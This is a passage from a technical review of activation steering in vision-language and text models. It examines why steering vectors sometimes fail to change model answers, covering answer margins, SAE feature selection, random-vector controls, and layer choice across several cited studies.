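The head directs 96% of its attention to its own position. When Zhang applied the logit lens to the head's output, neither "yes" nor "no" appeared among the top five words in any of 50 cases. Zhang therefore describes the head as causal but not as where the model encodes the answer. Replacing the head's output with zeros or random vectors also caused flips, so the original output may have been helping to maintain the wrong answer. The donor's activation had a larger effect than zeros (p = 0.013), but its advantage over random vectors was of borderline significance (p = 0.056).

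According to Zhang, a finer method that flips at least 15% of answers at the encoding layers would reopen the question of whether the causal claim holds. The paper names two candidate methods, path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Either method would still need donors that favor a different answer from the one the model gave.

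Zhang also tried to correct the errors by adding LLaVA's middle-layer logits to its final logits. This corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors and none of 51 prior overrides, which Zhang takes as evidence that the categories are real. But the correct answer was "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, so a general push toward "yes" would have had the same effect. The method even corrected six of seven perception failures, where no middle layer was supposed to rank the right answer first. Zhang doesn't claim that it improves accuracy across the whole benchmark.

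The paper's experiments don't establish that LLaVA, Qwen or InternVL3 encodes correct answers without using them, though the paper describes a real possibility. Experiments that change a feature and measure the output offer more direct evidence.

### How many of CLIP's features can steer it?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues set one SAE feature at a time to a very high value at every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is about 1 if all the probability moves to a single word and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

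Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its score exceeds 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) qualified, and they report that 10–15% is typical of the deeper layers. About 100 features moved nearly all the probability to one word. Many others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. They suggest that such features may not matter to CLIP's output, may affect it only in combination with other features, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

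If each of Agate's 15 features had an independent 11% chance of being steerable, one or two would be steerable on average, and none would be about 17% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Agate didn't choose the features at random and the two measurements differ. Joseph and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP and its word probabilities, which come from a summary token. LLaVA discards that token and uses the patches instead, so a feature with little effect on CLIP's word probabilities could still change a caption.

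Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested captions directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They steered LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 22 of the vision encoder, the same layer Agate used. In one example, they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem began to mention properties of pencils and eventually described only pencils. Setting features for knives and laptops to negative values made the model leave those objects out of its descriptions. Steering features at this layer can therefore add a noun to the output or remove one.

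They also asked the model for a one-word description while setting one feature at a time to 100. They used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the 16 images that activated the feature most strongly. The table shows the average similarity.

| Input | Features tested | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

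For comparison, randomly paired images and class names scored 0.185, and correctly paired ones scored 0.283. Steering covered about half of that range. We can't tell from the averages whether most features worked moderately well or a minority worked very well.

Another difference is that Pach and colleagues replaced each patch vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which omits whatever the SAE can't represent, whereas Agate kept the original activation and added a vector to it. Replacement probably makes steering easier. The pencil poem shows that the language model uses at least some of CLIP's features, but not that the features Agate selected for "young" can produce that word.

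### Features that detect and features that promote

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two roles a feature can have. An input feature becomes active when a particular pattern appears in the text, and an output feature makes particular words more likely in the reply. The paper measures both roles in two text-only Gemma-2 models, using 100 randomly chosen features from each layer.

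For each feature, they first applied the logit lens to its decoder vector to obtain a list of 20 associated tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear on this list. To calculate the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list increased. The probability also carries a small penalty for low rank:

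output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 detected the word "primary" reliably, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strong steering with it produced "school" over and over, as if the model were continuing a text about a primary school. A feature in layer 22 associated with "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

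Arad and colleagues improved steering by removing features with low output scores. This filtering raised their combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%). The two- to threefold gain they describe compares their filtered results with scores published by AxBench's developers, which were lower than their own unfiltered results.

Agate selects features by AUROC, which corresponds to the input side of this distinction. The output score doesn't apply directly to CLIP because CLIP's vectors don't translate directly into LLaVA's vocabulary. Researchers could get an equivalent by amplifying each of the 15 features separately and recording LLaVA's logits for "young" and "old" when it describes the woman.

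A selection method can miss useful features even if every feature it selects is a promoter rather than a detector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. An SAE sometimes splits one concept among several features, and those with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well. A strict cutoff at 15 may therefore have excluded useful "young" features.

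### Averaging many features

Averaging 15 features can dilute the useful ones. At α = 16, Agate's vector includes each decoder row with a weight of 16/15, or about 1.07. If only two of the features promote "young", the other 13 mostly add changes unrelated to age. Pach and colleagues set a single feature to 100, although activation scales differ between SAEs, so 1.07 and 100 aren't directly comparable. Testing the 15 features separately would show whether any of them is effective on its own.

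*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to one version of the hypothesis that concepts are directions in activation space. In this version, lengthening a vector should strengthen its concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

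Two units in a later layer are enough to make the same steering direction raise a logit at one strength and lower it at a higher one. Suppose one unit switches on above α = 1 and raises the logit for "rabbit" by α − 1, and the other switches on above α = 3 and lowers it by 2(α − 3). At α = 3, the logit is 2 higher than without steering. At α = 5 it is back to its unsteered value, and at α = 6 it is 1 lower.

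So in Agate's experiment, testing six strengths can't rule out an effect at other strengths. It's also possible that 15 features each promote "young" on their own while their average doesn't, or that the average does something none of them does alone. The number of rabbit captions shows no clear sign of such a reversal, but it comes from only 12 drawings.

Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that it can happen but not that it is common. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that there is no better reason to call SAE vectors or differences of means natural. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats linearity as guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary differences of means fail. The vectors that Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt from SAE features kept most of the original vectors' effect, so combinations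 of features can work when the original vector does.

### What a random vector can produce

Shafran and Geva break the effect of a small steering step into three factors:

change in concept probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here v is the steering vector and J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. The vector r contains a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations (σ) and the correlation give more weight to tokens that are already probable. The three factors are, in order, capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are, and alignment measures whether steering favors those tokens over others.

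Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.4 when p is 20% and about 0.03 when p is 0.1%. With equal capacity and alignment, the same small step would change the first probability about 13 times as much as the second.

At strengths that preserved fluency, random directions also shifted probability mainly among tokens that were already likely. In contexts that already expressed a concept, they tended to align with it, so a random vector can appear to promote a concept just because the context had made the concept's words likely.

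The random-vector control missing from Agate's experiment therefore matters most for the duck-rabbit, where "rabbit" is a plausible answer before steering. It would be much less informative for the young/old drawings, since neither a random vector nor a poorly chosen "young" vector would be likely to make the model mention age.

A random control vector may disturb the output too little even when its length matches that of the real one, because differences of means had almost twice the capacity of random directions of the same length. Agate leaves two better controls for later work. One uses random features and could average 15 arbitrary decoder rows. The other uses permuted interpretations and could shuffle the "young" and "old" labels before selecting features. Both would use directions from the same SAE. Researchers could then scale each control vector until it changed LLaVA's word probabilities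 as much as the real one.

### Did the vector carry "young" or "old"?

Supporters of the override explanation can reply that the vector did change how the captions described hair, hats and lighting. If it also carried information about age, the language model received that information and still left it out of the captions.

The changed details support the first part of this reply but not the second. They show that the vector has the capacity to change the output, but to carry "young" it must also align with words about age. If the selected features respond to hair and clothing instead of age, a vector built from them would change the hat and leave the age alone, even if the model overrode nothing. An unrelated vector might change the same details.

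The evidence that the drawings activated both sets of features is also weaker than it appears. Agate counted the "young" features as active if they exceeded their median activation on pictures of old women, and used the equivalent rule for the "old" features. About half the ordinary pictures of old women would pass this test for "young" features too. Seven of the eight drawings passed both tests. If each drawing had clearly shown one age and had a 50% chance of passing the test for the other, seven or more would pass both about 3.5% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a difference in style between the drawings and the generated portraits could also have raised the activations.

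A direct test would use pictures that the model already describes in terms of age. Agate has 27 unambiguous pictures of old women, and LLaVA probably describes some of them as "old" or "elderly". If adding the "young" vector removed those words or replaced them with "young", the vector would encode age, and its failure on the drawings would suggest a problem at a later stage. If only the descriptions of hair and hats changed, the vector itself would be the more likely cause of the failure.

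## Third explanation: the push reaches the answer but is too small to change it

A model that scores "duck" above "rabbit" writes "duck" whether the lead is wide or narrow. On this account, the steering vector raises the score of "rabbit", and the language model does not override that effect, but the increase is smaller than the lead, so the caption stays the same.

### When a push produces a flip

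The lead is the answer margin:

m = logit(current answer) − logit(target answer)

Let g be the gradient of the opposite difference, the target's logit minus the current answer's, with respect to the activation at the point of steering. Each number in g gives the rate at which that difference grows as the corresponding number in the activation increases. If the push is small, adding αv changes the difference by about α(g·v). The difference starts at −m, so the target takes the lead when

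α(g·v) > m

With the earlier vector v = (0, 1, −0.5), α = 4 and g = (0.5, 0.1, −0.01), g·v is 0.105 and the push is 0.42. The answer is most sensitive to the first dimension, where v is zero, so a fairly long vector produces a small push. If the experimenter adds v at many positions, as Agate did at every image patch, the push depends on the sum of g·v over those positions.

A push of 0.42 flips the answer when the margin is 0.3, putting the target ahead by 0.12. When the margin is 2.0, the same push leaves the current answer ahead by 1.58. If these are the only two possible answers, the target's probability rises from 43% to 53% in the first case and from 12% to 17% in the second. The vector had the same effect on the scores both times, but an experimenter who counts flips would record one success and one failure. If the linear estimate held for larger pushes, α = 20 would give a push of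 2.1 and flip the second answer too.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same kind of relation for text models: the log-odds between two concepts change linearly with steering strength. It assumes that concept vectors are nearly at right angles. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, scores also shift linearly with α, while the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. On the curve's flat lower part, a word's probability can double and still be too low for the word to appear in a sample of captions.

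Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring scores instead of flips. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits a line to the average score difference at several steering strengths and uses the slope to measure steerability. Where the linear estimate holds, the slope is the average of g·v and doesn't depend on the margins.

### Where the linear estimate fails

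The flip condition is exact if we replace α(g·v) with the true change in the score difference. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proves this for small numerical errors, showing that a competing word overtakes the leading word exactly when it gains more than the original gap between their scores. *FLIP* (2026), which edits activations in vision-language models, shows that the unembedding matrix gives the exact shift in the logits when the final activation is changed. The effect of a change at an earlier layer is harder to predict because the change must pass through the remaining layers, and g describes only their response to a very small push.

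In the middle layers, g can also differ greatly from the direction that directly raises the target word's logit. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered text models toward a different tool, then removed the part of the vector that directly raised the score of the tool's name. Steering lost nearly all its effect at the last layer but kept most of it in the most effective middle layers. Still, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the direct effect on the target word predicted which concepts were steerable in five text models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

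*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as α grows, steering every position of a text prompt brings the scores toward a limit that depends only on v. Under a very strong push, the original margin therefore no longer matters, and the target wins only if v alone favors it, even if weaker pushes in the same direction helped it.

The slope may also be almost flat at realistic sizes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scaled a steering vector to match the change in a text model's own activations between tasks, and the answer margin barely changed. The usual, much larger vector changed the answer. This may be because the slope stays shallow but α is large, or because the slope gets steeper as α increases.

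Increasing α until the answer flips often degrades the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the score difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. A fluency guard limits α, so it also limits the margin a given vector can overcome.

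### Which inputs are close to flipping?

If margins differ between pictures, one vector should flip some answers and leave others unchanged. Small changes to a picture do gradually shift the balance between answers. Takatsuki and colleagues produced a shift by rotating the duck-rabbit slightly, and it also occurred with 50 generated pictures that resemble the duck-rabbit.

Answers with small margins also change more easily under other disturbances. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) slightly edited French questions and found that, in all six text models, correct answers most often became wrong in the quarter with the smallest probability gap between the top two options. When *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, that gap separated answers that flipped from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*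 (2026) uses the gap to decide when to steer a vision-language model, and doesn't steer when one next word is clearly the most probable.

None of this shows that margins predict the effect of a steering vector, and in at least one steering experiment the chance of a flip hardly varied with the initial margin. This is consistent with the inequality, because the gradient g also changes from picture to picture. If g·v varies more than m does, the margin alone will predict flips poorly.

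### From one word to a caption

The flip condition compares two possible next words, but a caption contains many words, and often the outcome depends on only one of them. After "a drawing of a", the model outputs "duck" or "rabbit", then predicts the rest of the caption from text that includes that word. Even a full-strength push later in the sentence may change only a detail, such as the description of the ears.

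In text reasoning, correcting a few tokens can change whether a model solves a problem. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a larger model corrected selected tokens while a small one worked through 400 problems. On 152 of them, the small model went from no correct solution in eight attempts to at least one.

The model can also write a caption that names neither interpretation. Suppose the next word can be "woman", "old" or "young", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Raising the logit of "young" by 2 puts it ahead of "old", but the model still writes "woman". To make the model write "young", the vector has to satisfy the inequality for every competing word, each with its own margin and gradient.

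Agate's unsteered captions give a rough idea of how large a push would be needed to change the answer. For ten images, four of them young/old drawings, at least 95% of the 40 neutral responses named neither interpretation. If a model mentions age 5% of the time, the log-odds of mentioning it are about −2.9, and a push of 0.42 would raise the rate to 7.4%. With one caption per setting, even several such pushes could have gone unnoticed among the young/old drawings, none of which flipped.

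### Scores and flips in ten models

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, measured both score changes and flips. They tested ten open-weight vision-language models from five families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Most questions asked which quarter of a photograph contained a named object, with four lettered options. They used 30 or 50 photographs per quarter, depending on the model.

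For each layer, Wang and Xu averaged the activations at the object's name in the question, separately for each of the four locations. To steer from one location to another, they added the difference between two averages:

h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

Wang and Xu call this direction patching, though it adds a vector and doesn't replace anything. At α = 1, the push equals the typical difference between the two locations, and they used α = 5 in their main experiments. They always calculated the averages from photographs other than the one they were steering.

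Wang and Xu measured the flip effect as the rate of target answers with the steering vector minus the rate with a random vector of the same length. They calculated the gain in the target letter's logit in the same way. Agate's experiment had no random-vector control. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which steers text models between "yes" and "no", uses random directions at right angles to its steering vector as a control.

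The table shows the flip effects for three prompts: answer with just the letter ("letter only"), think step by step ("step by step"), and describe where you saw the object before giving the letter ("describe first"). The last three columns use the layer where "describe first" worked best.

| Model | Letter only, best layer | Letter only | Step by step | Describe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.156 (layer 16) | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.136 |
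| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.089 (layer 32) | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.117 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.168 (layer 16) | 0.158 | 0 | 0.103 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.168 (layer 12) | 0.114 | 0 | 0.153 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.236 (layer 16) | 0.236 | 0 | 0.164 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.097 (layer 24) | 0.097 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.178 (layer 12) | 0.178 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 (layer 20) | 0.097 | 0 | 0.064 |
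| Gemma-3-27B | 0.081 (layer 24) | 0.081 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.325 (layer 12) | 0.069 | 0 | 0.403 |

The figures vary somewhat between runs, which is probably why Qwen-7B's second figure is higher than its supposed best.

With the letter-only prompt, steering had a positive effect in every model. Applying a vector for the wrong axis, or the right vector at a word other than the object's name, changed the rate by about 0.03 at most. Steering had almost no effect in the earliest layers and worked only from the middle layers on, although previous research had found the location information in early layers.

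This delay is less clear in the other experiments. On GQA, a different collection of photographs, three of the four models with full results already had flip effects of about 0.08 at layer 4, and the fourth was similar. For questions about color, the effect peaked at layer 4 in four models. Wang and Xu recalculated the averages at every layer, so the length of the vector varied with depth. A short vector may explain part of the weak early effect. In late layers, the effect disappeared again, probably because later positions had already received the relevant information from the object's name.

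### A higher score without a flip

With the step-by-step prompt, steering flipped no more of InternVL3-8B's answers than the random baseline did. The target letter's logit still rose by 0.421 on average (95% interval 0.341 to 0.501), so the push had some effect on the scores. The table compares InternVL3-8B with three other models.

| Model | Letter only: gain | Letter only: flip effect | Step by step: gain | Step by step: flip effect |
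|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.252 | 0.156 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.855 | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.002 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.527 | 0.168 | 0.311 | 0.042 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.850 | 0.236 | 0.421 | 0 |

Steering flipped some answers in InternVL2.5 but none in InternVL3-8B, even though the gain was smaller in InternVL2.5. Larger margins in InternVL3-8B would explain this, but Wang and Xu don't report the margins. They also steered LLaVA between "left" and "right" on two-option questions. The target's logit rose by about the same amount with the letter-only prompt (0.40) as with the step-by-step prompt (0.44), but the flip effect was 0.17 with the letter-only prompt and zero with the step-by-step prompt. So something other than the size of the push, plausibly the margin, made the difference.

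These gains don't correspond exactly to α(g·v), which measures the change in one logit relative to another. If steering raised the scores of all four letters by 0.42, the gaps between the target and the other three would stay the same.

It also matters when the scores are read. Wang and Xu read the scores of the four letters immediately after the prompt, where a model told to think step by step is about to begin a sentence. Unlike "B", "C" and "D", "A" is a common first word in English, so it could have a large lead for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

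To check the timing, they let three models write out their reasoning without steering, stopped them just before the answer letter, and applied the vector to the object's name in the question. At layer 16, the target's logit rose by 0.430 in LLaVA, 0.309 in Qwen-7B and 0.538 in InternVL3-8B. The flip effects, in the same order, were 0.125, 0.011 and −0.005. In LLaVA, most of the missing effect had returned by the time the model answered. InternVL3-8B still didn't flip, perhaps because its reasoning had already stated the original location and given that letter a large lead.

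### Prompts that restore the effect

When the prompt asked for a description first, all ten models showed a positive flip effect, including the eight that had shown almost none with the step-by-step prompt. A shorter prompt that told the model to note the object's position relative to the center gave similar results. Wang and Xu conclude that the intervention can reach the answer when the model attends to the picture as it reasons, but not when it reasons abstractly in text.

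However, both descriptive prompts also end by asking for only the letter, and the step-by-step prompt doesn't. That request could have made the letters plausible next words again without changing how the model used the picture. Adding that request to the step-by-step prompt and steering the object's name again would separate the two explanations.

The size of the largest increase also depends on which layer's letter-only effect is used for comparison. Janus-Pro's flip effect of 0.403 is 5.8 times its letter-only effect at the same layer, the ratio Wang and Xu emphasize, but only about 1.2 times its letter-only effect at the best layer.

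### Raising the strength

If the push were only too small, a larger α should flip the answers with the smallest margins first. Wang and Xu tried strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10. In InternVL3-8B, the flip effect rose from 0.017 to 0.167 with the letter-only prompt but was zero at every strength with the step-by-step prompt. The effect also stayed at or near zero in seven other models. This is evidence against a pure threshold account, in which the prompt changes only the margin and a strong enough vector can always overcome it.

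The evidence isn't conclusive. If InternVL3-8B's gain had kept growing in proportion to α, it would have been about 0.84 at α = 10, still too small to flip any answer if every margin exceeded 1. The gain may have grown less than that, since doubling α from 5 to 10 barely increased flips even with the letter-only prompt. But a larger margin can't be the whole explanation, because at the same strength, the gain with the step-by-step prompt was less than a quarter of the gain with the letter-only prompt.

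Steering at another position indicates more clearly what limits the effect. Wang and Xu added the same type of vector at the last token of the prompt instead of at the object's name. In InternVL3-8B on GQA, with the step-by-step prompt, the flip effect at layer 16 was 0.148, while steering the object's name produced none. The photographs, prompt and measured scores were the same, so the margins must have been the same too. At least some of them were small enough to overcome, and the difference must come from g·v, which depends on where the vector is added.

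With the letter-only prompt, InternVL3-8B's effect at the last token was 0.455 at layer 20, compared with at most 0.112 at the object's name. Other models differed:

- In Qwen-7B, steering at the last token with the step-by-step prompt gave flip effects of 0.072, 0.211, 0.356 and 0.069 as α rose from 1 to 10. A linear estimate can't describe that decline.
- Qwen-32B had an effect of 0.431 with a prompt that asked it to end with "Final Answer" and a letter, but 0.019 with the letter-only prompt.
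- In Janus-Pro on GQA, the vector reduced the rate of target answers by as much as 0.130 with the letter-only prompt.

The results for InternVL3-14B at α = 10 contradict each other. One table shows no effect at the last token for any layer or prompt, but another gives 0.344 at layer 36 with the letter-only prompt.

### From scores to written answers

Wang and Xu also let the models generate up to 128 tokens while they steered the object's name toward a wrong location. With the letter-only prompt, accuracy fell by 9 to 21 percentage points in nine of the ten models. InternVL3-8B's accuracy, for example, dropped from 77.5% to 56.9%.

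Accuracy also fell with the step-by-step prompt, even in models with almost no immediate flips. LLaVA went from 55.8% to 40.6% and Gemma-3-12B from 45.8% to 30.3%. In both, the wrong target answers also increased more than with a random vector. A push that is too small to change the first letter score can still change a word in the reasoning that follows, which can lead to a different answer. Measuring only the next token would miss this. We can learn little from this test about InternVL2.5 and Qwen-32B, because their accuracy with this prompt was already below 10%, under the 25% expected from guessing.

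Janus-Pro shows the opposite mismatch. Its flip effect of 0.403 with the "describe first" prompt is the largest in that comparison, but steering didn't reduce the accuracy of its generated answers. Accuracy stayed at 50.0% with the letter-only prompt and rose from 57.5% to 60.3% with "describe first". Wang and Xu suggest that Janus-Pro generates answers through a pathway that their vector doesn't reach.

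A simpler explanation is that the two results may come from different layers, in which case they don't conflict. The generation test steered Janus-Pro at layer 16, but Wang and Xu don't state which layer produced the 0.403. On GQA, the model's letter-only flip effect fell from 0.315 at layer 12 to 0.002 at layer 16. Generating answers with the vector at layer 12 would show whether the choice of layer explains the difference.

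### One attention head in InternVL3-8B

Wang and Xu also looked for a component that blocks flips when the model is given the step-by-step prompt. They steered InternVL3-8B at layer 16 and switched off one attention head at a time in four later layers. Switching off head 21 of layer 27 raised the flip effect by 0.063. With the letter-only prompt, it changed the effect by only 0.007. They ran a similar search across nine layers of LLaVA. Switching off the best head from that search raised the effect by just 0.013 when they repeated the test with more photographs.

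The InternVL3-8B result is hard to interpret because the flip effect was already 0.095 with every head in place, whereas the paper's other tables report zero for the same model, prompt, layer and strength. The head may therefore reduce the effect without blocking it completely. Removing the head could also lower the original answer's score and narrow the margin, in which case the vector would cause more flips even though its push was no larger.

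### What determines the margin and the push

The threshold account explains why steering can have partial effects and why one vector flips some pictures but not others. The duck-rabbit results fit it well. If the twelve drawings have different margins, the number of rabbit captions should rise gradually with α, as it did from two to four.

But the inequality doesn't explain why a margin is large or a push is small. A language prior that favors "yellow" over "blue" would increase m, as the override explanation predicts. If later layers barely use the vector's direction, g·v would be small, and the answer might not flip even with a narrow margin. Both cases would be recorded as an answer that didn't flip, so a count of flips can't distinguish them.

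Measuring the logits at the word that decides the caption would distinguish them. For the young/old drawings, that means comparing "young" with "old" and with "woman" at several small values of α. The logit difference at α = 0 is the margin, and its slope with respect to α is g·v. If the slope is close to zero, the problem is probably the vector. If the slope is steep but "woman" starts several logits ahead, the next question is why the model leaves out the woman's age by default.

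## Does steering other layers or tokens succeed where one layer fails?

A vector added at one place in a model may fail because a later stage blocks it, or because the vector doesn't carry the concept the experimenter wants. Moving the intervention should help distinguish these causes, because steering at or after a blocking stage should succeed, while a vector that lacks the concept should fail wherever the experimenter adds it.

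In practice the test is harder to interpret, because researchers usually calculate a new vector from the activations at each layer, so the vector and its location change together. Agate's vectors couldn't be moved into the language model anyway, since the two networks use vectors of different sizes. If steering succeeds at a new location, the experimenter may have got past an obstacle, the new vector may simply be better, or the answer may be more sensitive to a push at that location.

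### Steering toward joy, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues tested the common shortcut of steering at the layer where a linear probe detects a concept best. They trained each probe to recognize five emotions in one kind of input and tested it on another, using 375 samples divided equally among text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on audio or images recognized emotions in text best at layer 27, the last of the language model's 28 layers (numbered from zero).

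To make a joy vector, they subtracted the mean activation for neutral samples from the mean for joyful samples, then removed the two directions in which activations vary most overall. They added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token of the reply. A separate text classifier then estimated the probability that the reply expressed joy. The table gives the average change in that probability over 30 text prompts.

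| Layers steered | Joy vector | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27, the best for probes | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |

At layer 27, the joy vector did no better than a random one. At the four earlier layers it had a large effect, and a simpler version did about as well (+0.573), so the exact method of constructing the vector mattered little.

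The paper's headline 26-fold gap (0.549 versus 0.021) compares steering four layers with steering one. Steering layer 18 alone has about seven times the effect of steering layer 27 alone. The table only partly supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap comes from the position of the layers and not their number. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131 to the effect, and going from one layer to four adds another 0.397, three-quarters of the total gain. Steering more layers also increases the total push. Each vector was 12% as long as the residual stream, so four that point the same way could add up to nearly half its length. The experiment didn't test a push of that size at a single layer.

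The ratios are also unstable because steering at layer 27 had no detectable effect. After subtracting the results for random vectors, the layer 27 effect falls to 0.002, and the four-layer effect is more than 300 times that size. Even the effect at layer 18 is uncertain, since its interval just includes zero.

A larger test strengthens the case for layer 18. The researchers steered each of the 28 layers separately, with 20 prompts and five random seeds. The effect was near zero in the first six and last three layers. Joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). These peaks are probably somewhat inflated because each is the best of 28 results, but the effect rose and fell in a single hump, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

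They also steered 12 pairs of layers, and whether adding a second layer helped depended partly on the concept. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. For sadness, six pairs did worse than the best single layer.

### Why the last layer is a poor place to steer

Layer 27 is the last layer, so a vector added there passes only through a final rescaling and the unembedding. It therefore raises and lowers the scores of mostly the same words at every position. A vector added at layer 18 passes through nine more layers, which can adapt its effect to the sentence.

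Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found evidence for this explanation in text-only models. They trained fixed vectors to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning. The vectors worked well in low and middle layers but much less well near the output, although the training signal was about as strong there. Letting the vector's strength vary with the activation at each token improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength didn't match the improvement. A fixed vector can therefore fail in a late layer because different tokens need different amounts of it, even if nothing blocks it.

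The gap between reading and steering is also smaller than it looks from the layer numbers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy had reached 95% of its peak by layer 20. With the three emotions combined, that was also the best layer for steering at the strength in the table. Choosing the earliest layer with near-peak probe accuracy would therefore have worked well.

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat reading and steering as separate if the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30 or if the two peaks were at least five layers apart. The three models they tested met only the second condition, with peaks seven to ten layers apart and correlations between 0.36 and 0.55. Layers where probes were more accurate thus tended to be better for steering too, although the best layer for probing was not the best for steering.

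They looked for a reason with the logit lens. In 90 runs, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary until layer 22, then entered the top 50 at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best just before this point, when the model has a stable representation of the emotion but hasn't yet turned it into words. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. This analysis puts the steering peak at layer 19, other parts of the paper put it at 18 or 20, and the probes level off at layer 20. These layers are too close together to establish whether the steering peak or the probe plateau comes first. The analysis also covers only one model, and having too few layers left after layer 27 would explain the failure there equally well.

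### Two successes and a failure

The same team repeated the joy experiment in Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, choosing four layers at similar relative depths. They also proposed a formula to predict the best layer for steering:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

θ is the lowest useful probe accuracy, and τ is the number of later layers that steering needs. Both were fitted separately for each model.

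| Model | Best layer for probes | Best layer for steering | Formula's prediction | Joy effect, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 | 20 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 | 16 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 | 10 | +0.022 |

The exact match for Qwen is weak evidence for the formula, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and had only one layer to predict. For MiniCPM, the prediction was nine layers too early, and no choice of θ and τ could have corrected it. After layer 10, the first factor never exceeds its value at layer 10 and the second keeps shrinking, so the formula can never place the steering peak later than the probe peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing a third factor, specific to each model.

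They also describe the best zone for steering as an architectural invariant, because the three steering peaks lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers, while the probe peaks range from 29% to 100%. Three models are too few to support that, since three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM's peak at layer 19 may also be noise, because steering four of its layers had no detectable effect (95% interval −0.064 to +0.122).

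The MiniCPM result is also a reason for caution about the wider argument. The researchers could read emotions in that model, but steering it at the layers that worked in other models had no effect. The steering vector may have been wrong, the last few layers may have blocked its effect, or the steering may have been too weak.

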